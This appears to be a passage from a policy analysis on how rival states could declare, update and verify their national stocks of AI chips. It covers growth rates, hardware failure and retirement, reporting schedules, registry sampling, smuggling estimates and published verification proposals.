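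Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia had licences and orders but had not shipped a single H200 to China. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. In March, according to CNAS, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity it had reserved for the H200 to its newer Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. Even if the two governments settled their differences, Nvidia would need time to restart H200 production.

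The next table applies these numbers to the two invented states. It assumes that A obtains a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which would bring its stock to 4.4 million.

| What B obtains in the year | B adds | B's new stock | A's stock divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips with home-made HBM, at Huawei's 2026 rate | 0.12 million | 1.0 million | 4.4 |
| As many chips as Huawei makes in 2026 | 0.88 million | 1.8 million | 2.5 |
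| The same, plus 3 million imported H200s | 3.88 million | 4.8 million | 0.9 |

After the same two declarations, A could therefore pull far ahead over the next year or B could overtake it, depending largely on a foreign government's decision about exports.

CNAS reports that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, has already sold its most advanced capacity through 2028. An official can therefore put a fairly firm upper limit on next year's world chip production. Who will get those chips is harder to predict because it depends on trade policy.

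### Extra lines for the declaration

Each of these gaps would be narrower if the declaration had one more line. State A's entries might look like this.

| Extra line | State A's entry |
|---|---|
| Use over the past six months | Training 10%, running models 50%, research and other work 40% |
| Readiness | 1,585 EFLOP/s with power, 529 EFLOP/s waiting |
| Government control | Government owns or has reserved 2%; three companies own half the stock |
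| Supply expected in the next 12 months | 2.3 million H100-equivalents |

The readiness line is the one to ask for first. If A gave only national totals, B would learn from this line that A was short of power, but not where. B could estimate much of this anyway from satellite images. A would have to admit some weakness, but B might be less alarmed by the total if it knew that a quarter of A's chips couldn't run.

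The line on use would harm companies more. If A had only a few large developers, their competitors, as well as B, would learn from a jump in the training share that a big new model was on the way. A could limit the damage by reporting late and rounding to the nearest ten percent. OpenAI has already disclosed the total power of the data centres it uses, so some companies may not mind giving rough figures. The larger problem is that operators can change what their chips do overnight. A figure for the capacity that leading developers rent under long contracts would be less informative about any one training run, but it would stay accurate for longer.

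A government's legal powers to control computing are public and the concentration of ownership is easy to estimate, so declaring them would give away little. The share that the government owns or has reserved is more sensitive, because declaring it would reveal how much computing the military has. The states could also promise to notify each other whenever a government redirected more than, say, 5 percent of the national stock. That would be the most valuable warning, but a government in a crisis would have strong reasons to break the promise.

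Future supply is the most lopsided of the four lines. A would reveal little by declaring it, since Nvidia publishes its plans and analysts estimate its output every quarter. B would risk more than it would by listing its chips by model, because a declaration of much use would have to show how many of its future chips relied on foreign memory, and so where tighter export controls would hurt most. B might reasonably refuse unless A declared in return how many chips it intended to let B buy, which A knows more about than B does.

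## Keeping the declaration current as hardware changes

Launcher totals changed slowly, but AI chips arrive so quickly that a declared total can be badly out of date within months. New chip designs also make old units and thresholds less useful, even if the numbers are accurate.

### Growth of the world's stock

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI computing capacity, which differ mainly because they cover different periods. Using data up to late 2025, it estimated that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1). It presents this as growth in total capacity, but fitted the trend to the amount of computing that chip makers sold each quarter. In October 2026, it estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The longer period includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s.

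The stock can grow faster or slower than the annual additions to it. It tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which means about 13 million were added that year. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, another 33 million would be added and the stock would reach 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. If additions kept growing at that rate, the stock's annual growth would gradually settle at 2.5-fold too.

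Growth may slow further. Epoch AI notes that the big cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, while chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At those rates, the computing capacity added each year would be about 2.2 times the amount added the year before. The October analysis found some signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

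A single supplier's shipments can jump suddenly. Broadcom supplies TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom therefore shipped almost as much computing capacity in three months as State A has in total.

### How quickly a total goes out of date

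A stock that triples in a year grows by about 9.6 percent a month, compounded. The table shows how much larger the real stock would be than the declared one. The launcher column uses the 5 percent annual change in the American total under New START.

| Age of the figure | Launchers, 5% a year | Stock that doubles yearly | Stock that triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 6% | 10% |
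| 3 months | 1.2% | 19% | 32% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 41% | 73% |
| 12 months | 5% | 100% | 200% |

After six months, a stock that triples every year is 1.7 times its declared size. To keep the difference within 10 percent, a state would need to update its declaration about every 32 days. A launcher total growing by 5 percent a year would stay within 10 percent of its declared size for almost two years.

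Even monthly declarations would be less accurate than that, because compiling them takes time. If State A needed six weeks to collect reports and remove duplicates, its real stock would be 14 percent larger than the declared one when State B received the figure, and 24 percent larger by the time the next declaration arrived a month later.

Unequal growth also changes the comparison between the states. If A's stock triples in a year while B's doubles, A goes from 2,114 to 6,342 EFLOP/s and B from 874 to 1,748, so A's lead grows from 2.4-fold to 3.6-fold. The states would therefore need to declare their stocks as of the same date. If A declared its stock in January and B in July, A would seem to have only 1.7 times B's computing capacity, although by July it would have three times as much.

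China's stock similarly grew more slowly than the world's. According to Epoch AI figures in *Weekly*, an issue of a chip industry newsletter, Chinese companies' stock rose from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025. That is almost a fivefold increase, but Epoch AI's sales data imply that the world's stock grew about 12-fold over the same two years. The Chinese figures exclude smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. If its ministry's figures are right, China has since come closer to keeping pace, with growth of about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026.

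### Failures

A declaration also has to subtract chips that leave service. Failures are common in large training jobs, but they rarely destroy a chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, but the job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

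Faults in the chips or their memory caused just under a third of the interruptions. If each of these faults had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 3 percent of its chips a year. The real loss was probably much smaller, since a restart fixes many memory errors.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), an investor's analysis, makes the same point about a widely quoted H100 failure rate of 9 percent a year, which came from interruptions to an earlier Meta job. For actual replacements, Zeoli uses data from Delta, a research cluster whose 1,168 GPUs are the subject of *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). He calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36 percent for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and 0.82 percent for the H100. But the operators replaced only six cards, and the H100 rate depends on about two of them, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

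Other sources report much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. This figure includes hardware other than chips, and repaired hardware goes back into service. A declaration should probably keep chips under repair in the total and list them separately if there are many.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 percent of the computing stock disappears each year. The figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That seems too high even for Titan. *SSH-Net* (2026) analysed 19,319 of Titan's GPUs and found that 4,220 of them, or 22 percent, failed at least once. If 30 percent had failed each year, well over half would have failed within three years. GPUs at the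 top of Titan's cabinets also failed sooner than those at the bottom, so one failure rate may not suit every data centre.

The choice of loss rate matters if a government calculates its stock by adding up purchases. If purchases tripled every year, a 30 percent annual loss would make the stock about a fifth smaller than the sum of all purchases. A 3 percent loss would make it only about 3 percent smaller, which is less than the stock would grow in two weeks.

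### Retirement and resale

Owners usually retire chips because better ones are available, and later than many investors assume. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud business was shutting down its last P100s nine years after Nvidia introduced them, and that Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. The Tom's Hardware article *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes A100 contracts that run into 2029.

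Companies assume shorter lives in their accounts, where they spread a chip's cost over the years they expect to use it. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the big cloud companies lengthened these lives from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half years. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry believes two to three years would be more realistic. Nvidia replies that its customers' experience supports four to six years.

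Part of this dispute is about economic life. An owner who has already paid for a chip will keep it running as long as it earns more than its operating cost. Zeoli estimates that a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. A chip may therefore stay in use after it is obsolete by the standard reported in Fortune (2026), which is that its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it. A government could keep chips running even at a loss, so a rival should give more weight to how long they physically last.

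Chips stop being useful for the largest training runs much earlier. For five chip designs from the V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so State A's H100s may soon stop being used for such runs, though they could run finished models for years more.

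A shortage of electricity can lead owners to retire chips sooner, because new chips do more computing with the same power. The old chips may then go into storage, to a scrapyard or to a buyer abroad. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) describes the resale market as thin, and *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely move installed racks. Loan agreements also bar CoreWeave and two other cloud companies from selling their GPU servers. If resale grows, states will need to report used chips that cross their borders, so that the exporting state removes them from its declaration when the importing state adds them.

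Old chips make up a small share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, of which 1.04 million, or 6 percent, were more than two years old. The share has probably risen since, because 2024's large purchases are now ageing. Chips sold by the end of 2024, about 6.9 million H100-equivalents, would make up about 13 percent of the stock at the end of 2026 if the stock grew 2.6-fold that year.

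Old chips make up a larger share of the fleet when counted by number. Zeoli calculates that 39 percent of the cards would be more than two years old in a fleet growing by 50 percent a year. Rajgopal wants companies to publish tables of their chips' ages for investors, and a state could similarly add the year of installation to its list. A rival could then estimate which chips the state would soon replace.

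Because so few chips leave service, an old declaration still gives a fairly reliable minimum for a state's current stock, provided the state hasn't exported many chips. It is almost no help in estimating the maximum, the figure a rival would worry about.

### New chips and old units

Some of the growth in computing comes from better chips, and a simple chip count would miss it. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Broadcom's TPU shipments show a similar difference, with about 65 percent more chips but twice the computing capacity.

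Using FLOP/s solves that problem only while the chosen precision is still in common use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A treaty that had fixed its unit at 32 bits in 2019 would now measure arithmetic that AI developers seldom use. Dense 16-bit speed works for comparing A and B today, but it could become outdated in the same way. A 16-bit total would leave out the GB300's extra 4-bit speed. Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats to shrink further, so this problem may become less serious.

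A declaration would also need to change its reference chip from time to time, as the old one becomes outdated. Epoch AI chose the H100 for its H100-equivalents because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue and the B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's inference index already uses the GB300 instead of the H100.

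Fixed thresholds cover smaller installations as chips become more powerful. It takes three H100 servers to exceed the 2025 draft treaty's limit, but only one eight-chip B200 server, which is equivalent to 18 H100s. Over time, more universities and small companies would have to report.

A threshold that rises with the leading system has the opposite problem, because it exempts larger and larger clusters. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if it had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it began operating. In March 2025, when the leader had 200,000 chips, that meant about 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. With a leader the size of Colossus 2, the threshold would be about 15,000 H100s. A state could then add 100 clusters of 10,000 H100s each without declaring any of them, and together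 they would equal almost half of State A's stock.

A better approach would be for states to review units and thresholds once a year and keep declaring every cluster already on the list. When they changed a unit, they could report in both the old and new units for a year and recalculate earlier declarations. Reporting in both units would have explained the jump in China's official figure from 90 to 788 EFLOP/s in early 2025.

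The states would need to update their shared table of chip specifications more often. Epoch AI estimates that older generations of Nvidia chips fall below half of the company's total computing capacity about four years after their introduction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports a faster change in sales, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, largely displacing the H100 and H200 during 2025. The states could agree to add each new chip's specifications within a month of installing the first large batch.

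### Reporting more often

Having every owner report monthly would be the simplest way to keep the total current, but it would be a lot of work. A government could instead ask its largest owners for monthly reports and everyone else for reports twice a year. Suppose small owners held a fifth of State A's stock and their figures were six months old. If their holdings had grown at the tripling rate, A's total would be only about 8 percent too low.

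Alternatively, a state could report whenever its stock had grown by 10 percent since the last declaration. A would have to report about every 32 days if its stock tripled yearly, and B about every 50 days if its stock doubled yearly. If either state sped up its purchases, it would automatically have to report more often. But each government would still need recent reports from owners to know when its stock had grown by 10 percent.

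Notices of large additions would require less work than a regular total, but they can't replace it, because a state could split a large purchase into smaller batches. A notice for every new batch of at least 50,000 B200s would cover any single addition above about 5 percent of A's stock. The largest sites grow in big steps. Epoch AI's record went from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June.

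Reports of flows would be easier to collect than full counts, because a few chip makers sell most of the world's AI computing capacity. Each month or quarter, the state would start with its last declaration, add new chips and subtract those that had left. State A's account for one quarter might look like this.

| Entry | H100 | B200 | EFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last declaration | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,114 |
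| New chips installed | 0 | +300,000 | +675 |
| Used chips sold abroad | −20,000 | 0 | −20 |
| Chips scrapped | −5,000 | 0 | −5 |
| New total | 975,000 | 800,000 | 2,764 |

Mistakes in the flows would carry over from one report to the next. If A missed 5 percent of its new chips for a year while its stock tripled, its declared total would end up about 3 percent too low. A full count once a year would correct this, but owners would still have to report when they installed the chips.

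Declared purchase plans would give a rival the earliest warning. If A had declared plans to add 2.3 million H100-equivalents over the next year, B could notice when deliveries outpaced them. But plans change. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply of Nvidia servers after years of apparently insatiable demand. A state could also exaggerate its plans to discourage a rival or understate them to avoid alarm.

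| Remedy | What a rival learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals | The stock to within about 10%, plus the delay in compiling it | Work for owners |
| Notices of large additions | Sudden jumps | Misses many small purchases |
| Flow reports | Which chips arrived or left | Mistakes carry over until the next full count |
| Purchase plans | Likely growth over the next year | Plans change and states can bluff |
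| Yearly review of units | How new chips compare with old ones | Does nothing to update the count |

Flow reports every quarter, a full count every year and notices of large additions would probably give the best accuracy for the work involved.

### Projecting an old figure forward

A sceptic could reply that frequent reports are unnecessary because a rival can forecast growth. Epoch AI notes that makers usually sell a chip weeks or months after producing its main parts, so data on components give some indication of future sales. Satellite images can also show data centres under construction. The rival could therefore add the expected growth to a six-month-old declaration.

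If the growth rate is roughly right, that is much better than using the old figure unchanged. If B assumed that A's stock was tripling yearly when it was only doubling, B's estimate after six months would be 22 percent too high. The opposite mistake would make the estimate 18 percent too low. B knows its own stock, so its estimate of A's lead would be off by the same percentage.

Past data allow a rough test of two simple projections, one that repeats the percentage growth of the previous six months and one that repeats the absolute increase. The first row of the table uses Epoch AI's world sales data, and the others use the Chinese ministry's totals.

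| Projection | Old figure unchanged | Same percentage growth | Same absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, December 2024 to June 2025 | 46% too low | 4% too high | 20% too low |
| China, December 2025 to June 2026 | 27% too low | 47% too high | 9% too high |
| China, March to September 2026 | 27% too low | 30% too high | 5% too high |

Projecting from percentage growth worked very well for the world, but for China, whose growth had slowed sharply, it did worse than leaving the figure unchanged. Repeating the absolute increase worked well for China but missed much of the world's growth in early 2025. An official would not have known in advance which method to trust, and three tests, two of which overlap, are too few to establish a typical error.

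Data on orders and construction should improve on these simple methods, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its data cover 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Even if an official knew the capacity of those sites exactly, a 30 percent error in the rest would make the total wrong by about 17 percent. Trade policy can also change which country gets the chips.

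Projections are much more accurate when the gaps between declarations are shorter. If B assumed that A's stock was tripling each year when it was only doubling, B's estimate would be about 11 percent too high after three months. Quarterly declarations with a projection in between could be almost as accurate as monthly declarations without one, as long as A wasn't deliberately speeding up. A projection from past growth would miss a sudden build-up, which is what a rival would most need to notice.

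## Checking that a declaration is true and complete

State A has to check that State B's declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if the chips listed exist and match their descriptions, and complete if B has left none out. The declaration would be incorrect if B listed a million Ascend 910Cs but had only 900,000, and incomplete if B had every chip it listed but also 100,000 unlisted H100s.

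A state that wants to look strong might list chips it doesn't have, and a state that wants to avoid alarming its rivals might leave some out. Satellites could catch both kinds of cheating in declarations of missile silos. For chips, a few hundred spot checks can show that a list is mostly correct, but visits to declared sites can't show that there are no undeclared sites.

### Checking the chips on the list

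Inspectors need a registry with the serial number, model and location of each chip. B could keep the registry secret and give A only the totals and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the registry. If B later changed an entry, the registry would no longer match the hash. After receiving the hash, A would pick entries at random, and B would have to show those chips to A's inspectors.

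If 1 percent of the entries are false, the chance that 300 entries drawn at random are all true is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors who check 300 entries therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

| Share of entries that are false | False entries among B's 1.5 million chips | Draws needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75,000 | 59 |
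| 1% | 15,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 2,995 |

The length of the list hardly matters, so 300 draws would work as well for 15 million chips as for 1.5 million.

But the inspectors have to draw from the whole list. Suppose B has 100 sites of equal size, and all the false entries are for one site. Three hundred random draws would send inspectors to about 95 of the sites. If they checked 30 chips at each of ten sites to save on travel, they would still make 300 checks, but their chance of finding the false entries would fall to 10 percent. Visiting ten randomly chosen sites every quarter would raise that chance to about 34 percent over a year.

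Inspectors can't sample military chips if B includes them in its national total without saying where they are. If these chips made up 5 percent of the stock, A would have to trust B's count of 75,000 chips. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

At each site, inspectors should test the chips as well as look at them. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British research institute, describes how smugglers have deceived auditors and falsified the documents that name a chip's final user. An inspector could run a short job on each sampled chip and read its serial number electronically. The test would also reveal a slow chip listed as a faster model.

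Inspectors should also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry. This would find undeclared chips at declared sites, which checking the list alone would miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing another method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compares nuclear facilities with their building plans to check for hidden rooms. Cameras and guarded exits could then show whether chips moved between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up joint monitoring of exits in under two years, and notes that the START treaty included a similar measure.

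### Checking locations remotely

Chips could also be used to help verify their own location. A server at a known address would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can only make a chip seem further away than it is. Replies to several servers would narrow down the location.

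This method could often identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that introducing it would take two to four years. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in its place. According to the paper, it is doubtful that current chips would withstand a well-funded government's attempt to extract the key. The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips. The bill advanced in March 2026, according to BISI.

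The method would work better for controlling smuggling than for checking a declaration between rivals. Two-thirds of B's chips come from Huawei, and A would have little reason to trust the keys inside them. B might also distrust an American company's tracking system in its H20s. An undeclared chip could also stay offline.

### Estimating how many chips B should have

To check completeness, A can estimate how many chips B should have and compare the result with the declaration:

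expected stock = production + imports − exports − retired chips

The next table shows, in H100-equivalents, what A's account of B might look like if A knows B's production to within 20 percent and A's estimate of smuggling has the same percentage uncertainty as Epoch AI's estimate for China.

| Entry | Middle estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in B | 850,000 | 680,000 | 1,020,000 |
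| Legal imports | 75,000 | 73,000 | 77,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 100,000 | 44,000 | 242,000 |
| Exports and retired chips | −30,000 | −40,000 | −20,000 |
| Expected stock | 995,000 | 816,000 | 1,217,000 |

The range for the total assumes that the errors are unrelated. B declared about 884,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the range, so A has no proof that anything is missing. But B could have 1.2 million and have left out 330,000. Even if A could estimate B's production to within 5 percent, the top of the range would fall only to 1.14 million, because smuggling would then be the main source of error.

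### Counting the parts

A can improve its estimate of B's production by counting the parts that go into chips. An AI chip usually needs silicon from an advanced factory, specialised packaging to join its pieces, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates how much of each the leading chip designers use every quarter, and explains its method in its *AI chip components documentation*. One purpose of these estimates is to check the sales estimates by You and colleagues. If a company seemed to have sold more chips than the available memory could support, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

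Suppose A learns that B's chip makers have obtained 140 million gigabytes of HBM. Each 910C uses 128 gigabytes, so B's million declared 910Cs account for 128 million. The remaining 12 million would be enough for about 94,000 more chips, or 76,000 H100-equivalents. Some of that memory is probably in storage or went into faulty chips, so 94,000 is an upper limit on undeclared 910Cs. If A's figure for the memory could be wrong by 5 percent, the limit could be wrong by about 55,000 chips.

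This check works only for chips with HBM, so it would miss about half of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI's component data cover only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so A itself would have to compile the data for Huawei.

Stockpiles also complicate checking, because a company can make chips this year from parts it bought long ago. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled HBM and silicon dies before export controls took effect. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over three million advanced dies for Chinese companies. Each 910C needs two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs if all were suitable. Those chips would have more computing capacity than State B's whole declared stock.

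Outside estimates of Huawei's output still differ greatly. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. Part of the difference may come from how each source converts between chips, but a gap this large makes a margin of 20 percent for B's production look optimistic.

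New chips are easier to track than old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, whereas companies have already sold millions of AI chips without any central record of where they went. Rapid growth makes declarations go out of date, but it could also shrink the share of chips that are untracked. If the world's stock grows 2.7-fold a year and governments track every new chip from now on, that share will fall to 37 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and 5 percent after three. The old chips would still be more than enough for a secret training run, though.

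Retired chips need records too, or a state could claim to have scrapped chips it had hidden. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, governments could buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

### How uncertain the smuggling estimates are

Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips at the end of 2025, about a third of its total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also held 1.16 million H100-equivalents that were not smuggled, which puts the total between 1.45 million and 2.76 million. An outsider could not have disproved a Chinese declaration anywhere in that range.

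The main problem is that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI found allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If the allegations are all true, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of all smuggling, but 2.8 million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible, but its best guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

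Epoch AI also had to discount unproven allegations. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. But in the indictment they explicitly described only $510 million worth as reaching China, and Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports a plea of not guilty. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China.

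Other estimates agree reasonably well with Epoch AI's, but they aren't independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk based its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that estimate, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method to estimate black-market sales. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or how much they sell, the other two estimates are probably wrong too.

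Trade records provide some separate evidence. Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments differ by $3.2 billion, enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries often record the same shipment differently, for instance when it passes through a third country.

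The records are also hard to interpret. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's billing but only 1 to 2 percent of its shipments, according to Fortune (2025), so a buyer's address is weak evidence of where the chips went. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, but the customs category includes laptops as well as AI servers. C4ADS traced individual diverted chips through public documents, but it examined only six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

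A government can see more than outsiders can, since the servers from Malaysia appear in China's customs data. B could therefore make its declaration more convincing by letting A examine its customs records, although A might use them to find and close the smuggling routes.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

A can also look for the buildings where B might keep undeclared chips. A single site with 100,000 H100s would need about 120 megawatts, at the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and a large substation and cooling plant that satellites could photograph. But 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. The paper cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, most of which have nothing to do with AI. It therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings.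 By its estimate, a search would work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

The draft treaty is more optimistic. It rates how useful each method would be to international inspectors for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat useful | no use | no use |
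| Monitoring electricity use | very useful | no use | no use | no use |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

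The rating for satellites looks too high at the lower end, because 10,000 H100s need only about 12 megawatts, an ordinary size for a data centre. Satellites are also better at finding possible data centres than at confirming what they are. The draft treaty would have inspectors visit other sites that use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm that they aren't data centres.

Whistleblowers may also be less reliable than the table suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, because a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people. The project would still need people to buy the chips, build the site and maintain it. The paper notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so A would probably depend heavily on its own agencies.

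### How much 100,000 missing chips would matter

Suppose B had hidden 100,000 H100s. If it used them all for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, they could do:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is slightly more than B could do in a run using a tenth of its declared stock, about half the estimate for Grok 4, and 46 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet the hidden chips would equal only 11 percent of B's declared capacity and 5 percent of A's.

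The hidden chips would matter a great deal under a treaty that limited training, because at 35 percent utilisation they could exceed the 2025 draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours. A plain declaration sets no such limit, so B could do the same run openly by moving another 11 percent of its declared stock to training, and A would have no grounds for complaint. The hidden chips would also increase the number of AI agents B could run by only about 11 percent, or somewhat less if memory bandwidth were the limit. If A is concerned only with B's capabilities, it can therefore accept larger errors in a declaration than in a treaty with limits. But if A discovered that B had deliberately hidden the chips, it would have reason to doubt everything else B had declared.

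A would be unlikely to notice 100,000 missing H100s from its supply account. To detect them with much confidence, A would have to know B's stock to within about 10 percent, but the upper end of A's range is 22 percent above its middle estimate. A gap of that size could also be an honest mistake. If B's stock doubles every year, it grows by about 100,000 H100-equivalents in eight weeks, so A would first have to rule out late reports and a misunderstanding about the cut-off date.

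### What the verification proposals would require

Most verification proposals are for treaties that restrict how states use AI. Checking a declared stock is a smaller task, because one state doesn't need to know what another's chips are calculating.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest to what A needs. Under its proposal, states would keep a chip registry, let inspectors check random samples, and install cameras if necessary. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. According to the paper, finding the millions of existing chips would be difficult, and a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips.

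*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely separate layers of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two on devices that monitor the chips from outside. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The monitoring devices mostly check how known chips are used, so A could do without them. The paper's proposal to track random samples of chips from factory to destruction would help A more. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but AI may weaken them by reducing how many staff a secret project needs. The paper treats satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, since a determined state could evade them.

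In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that states can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties must cover even secret military uses. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. They expect satellites and intelligence to show only roughly how much a rival has invested in computing, which would help A judge whether B's total was plausible but not whether it was exact.

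The draft treaty has the most detailed timetable. States would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. Because most chips are in large clusters, states would register most chips early. The timetable assumes that governments have prepared in advance and are frightened enough of AI to cooperate fully. That would be a lot to expect of rivals that had agreed only to exchange figures.

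| Proposal | Most useful check for a declaration | When it could start | Admitted weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Registry, with inspections of random samples | Now, if governments allow access | Small hidden clusters |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Following samples of chips from factory to destruction; whistleblowers | Whistleblower programmes soon; devices after more research | Existing chips; secret projects with few staff |
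| Harack and colleagues | Satellites and intelligence for a rough total | Now for a rough total; about five years for rules on computing | AI inside weapons and other mobile devices |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Sales records, checked against reports from owners | First day for the largest clusters; two years for the smallest | No political will for the treaty yet |

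The draft treaty also outlines a gradual route. The United States and China would first track chips and make limited declarations, then confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of data centres each year. Limits and full verification would follow. On this route, A would receive B's first declarations before it had the right to inspect anything, and would have to judge them from sales records, trade data and its own intelligence.

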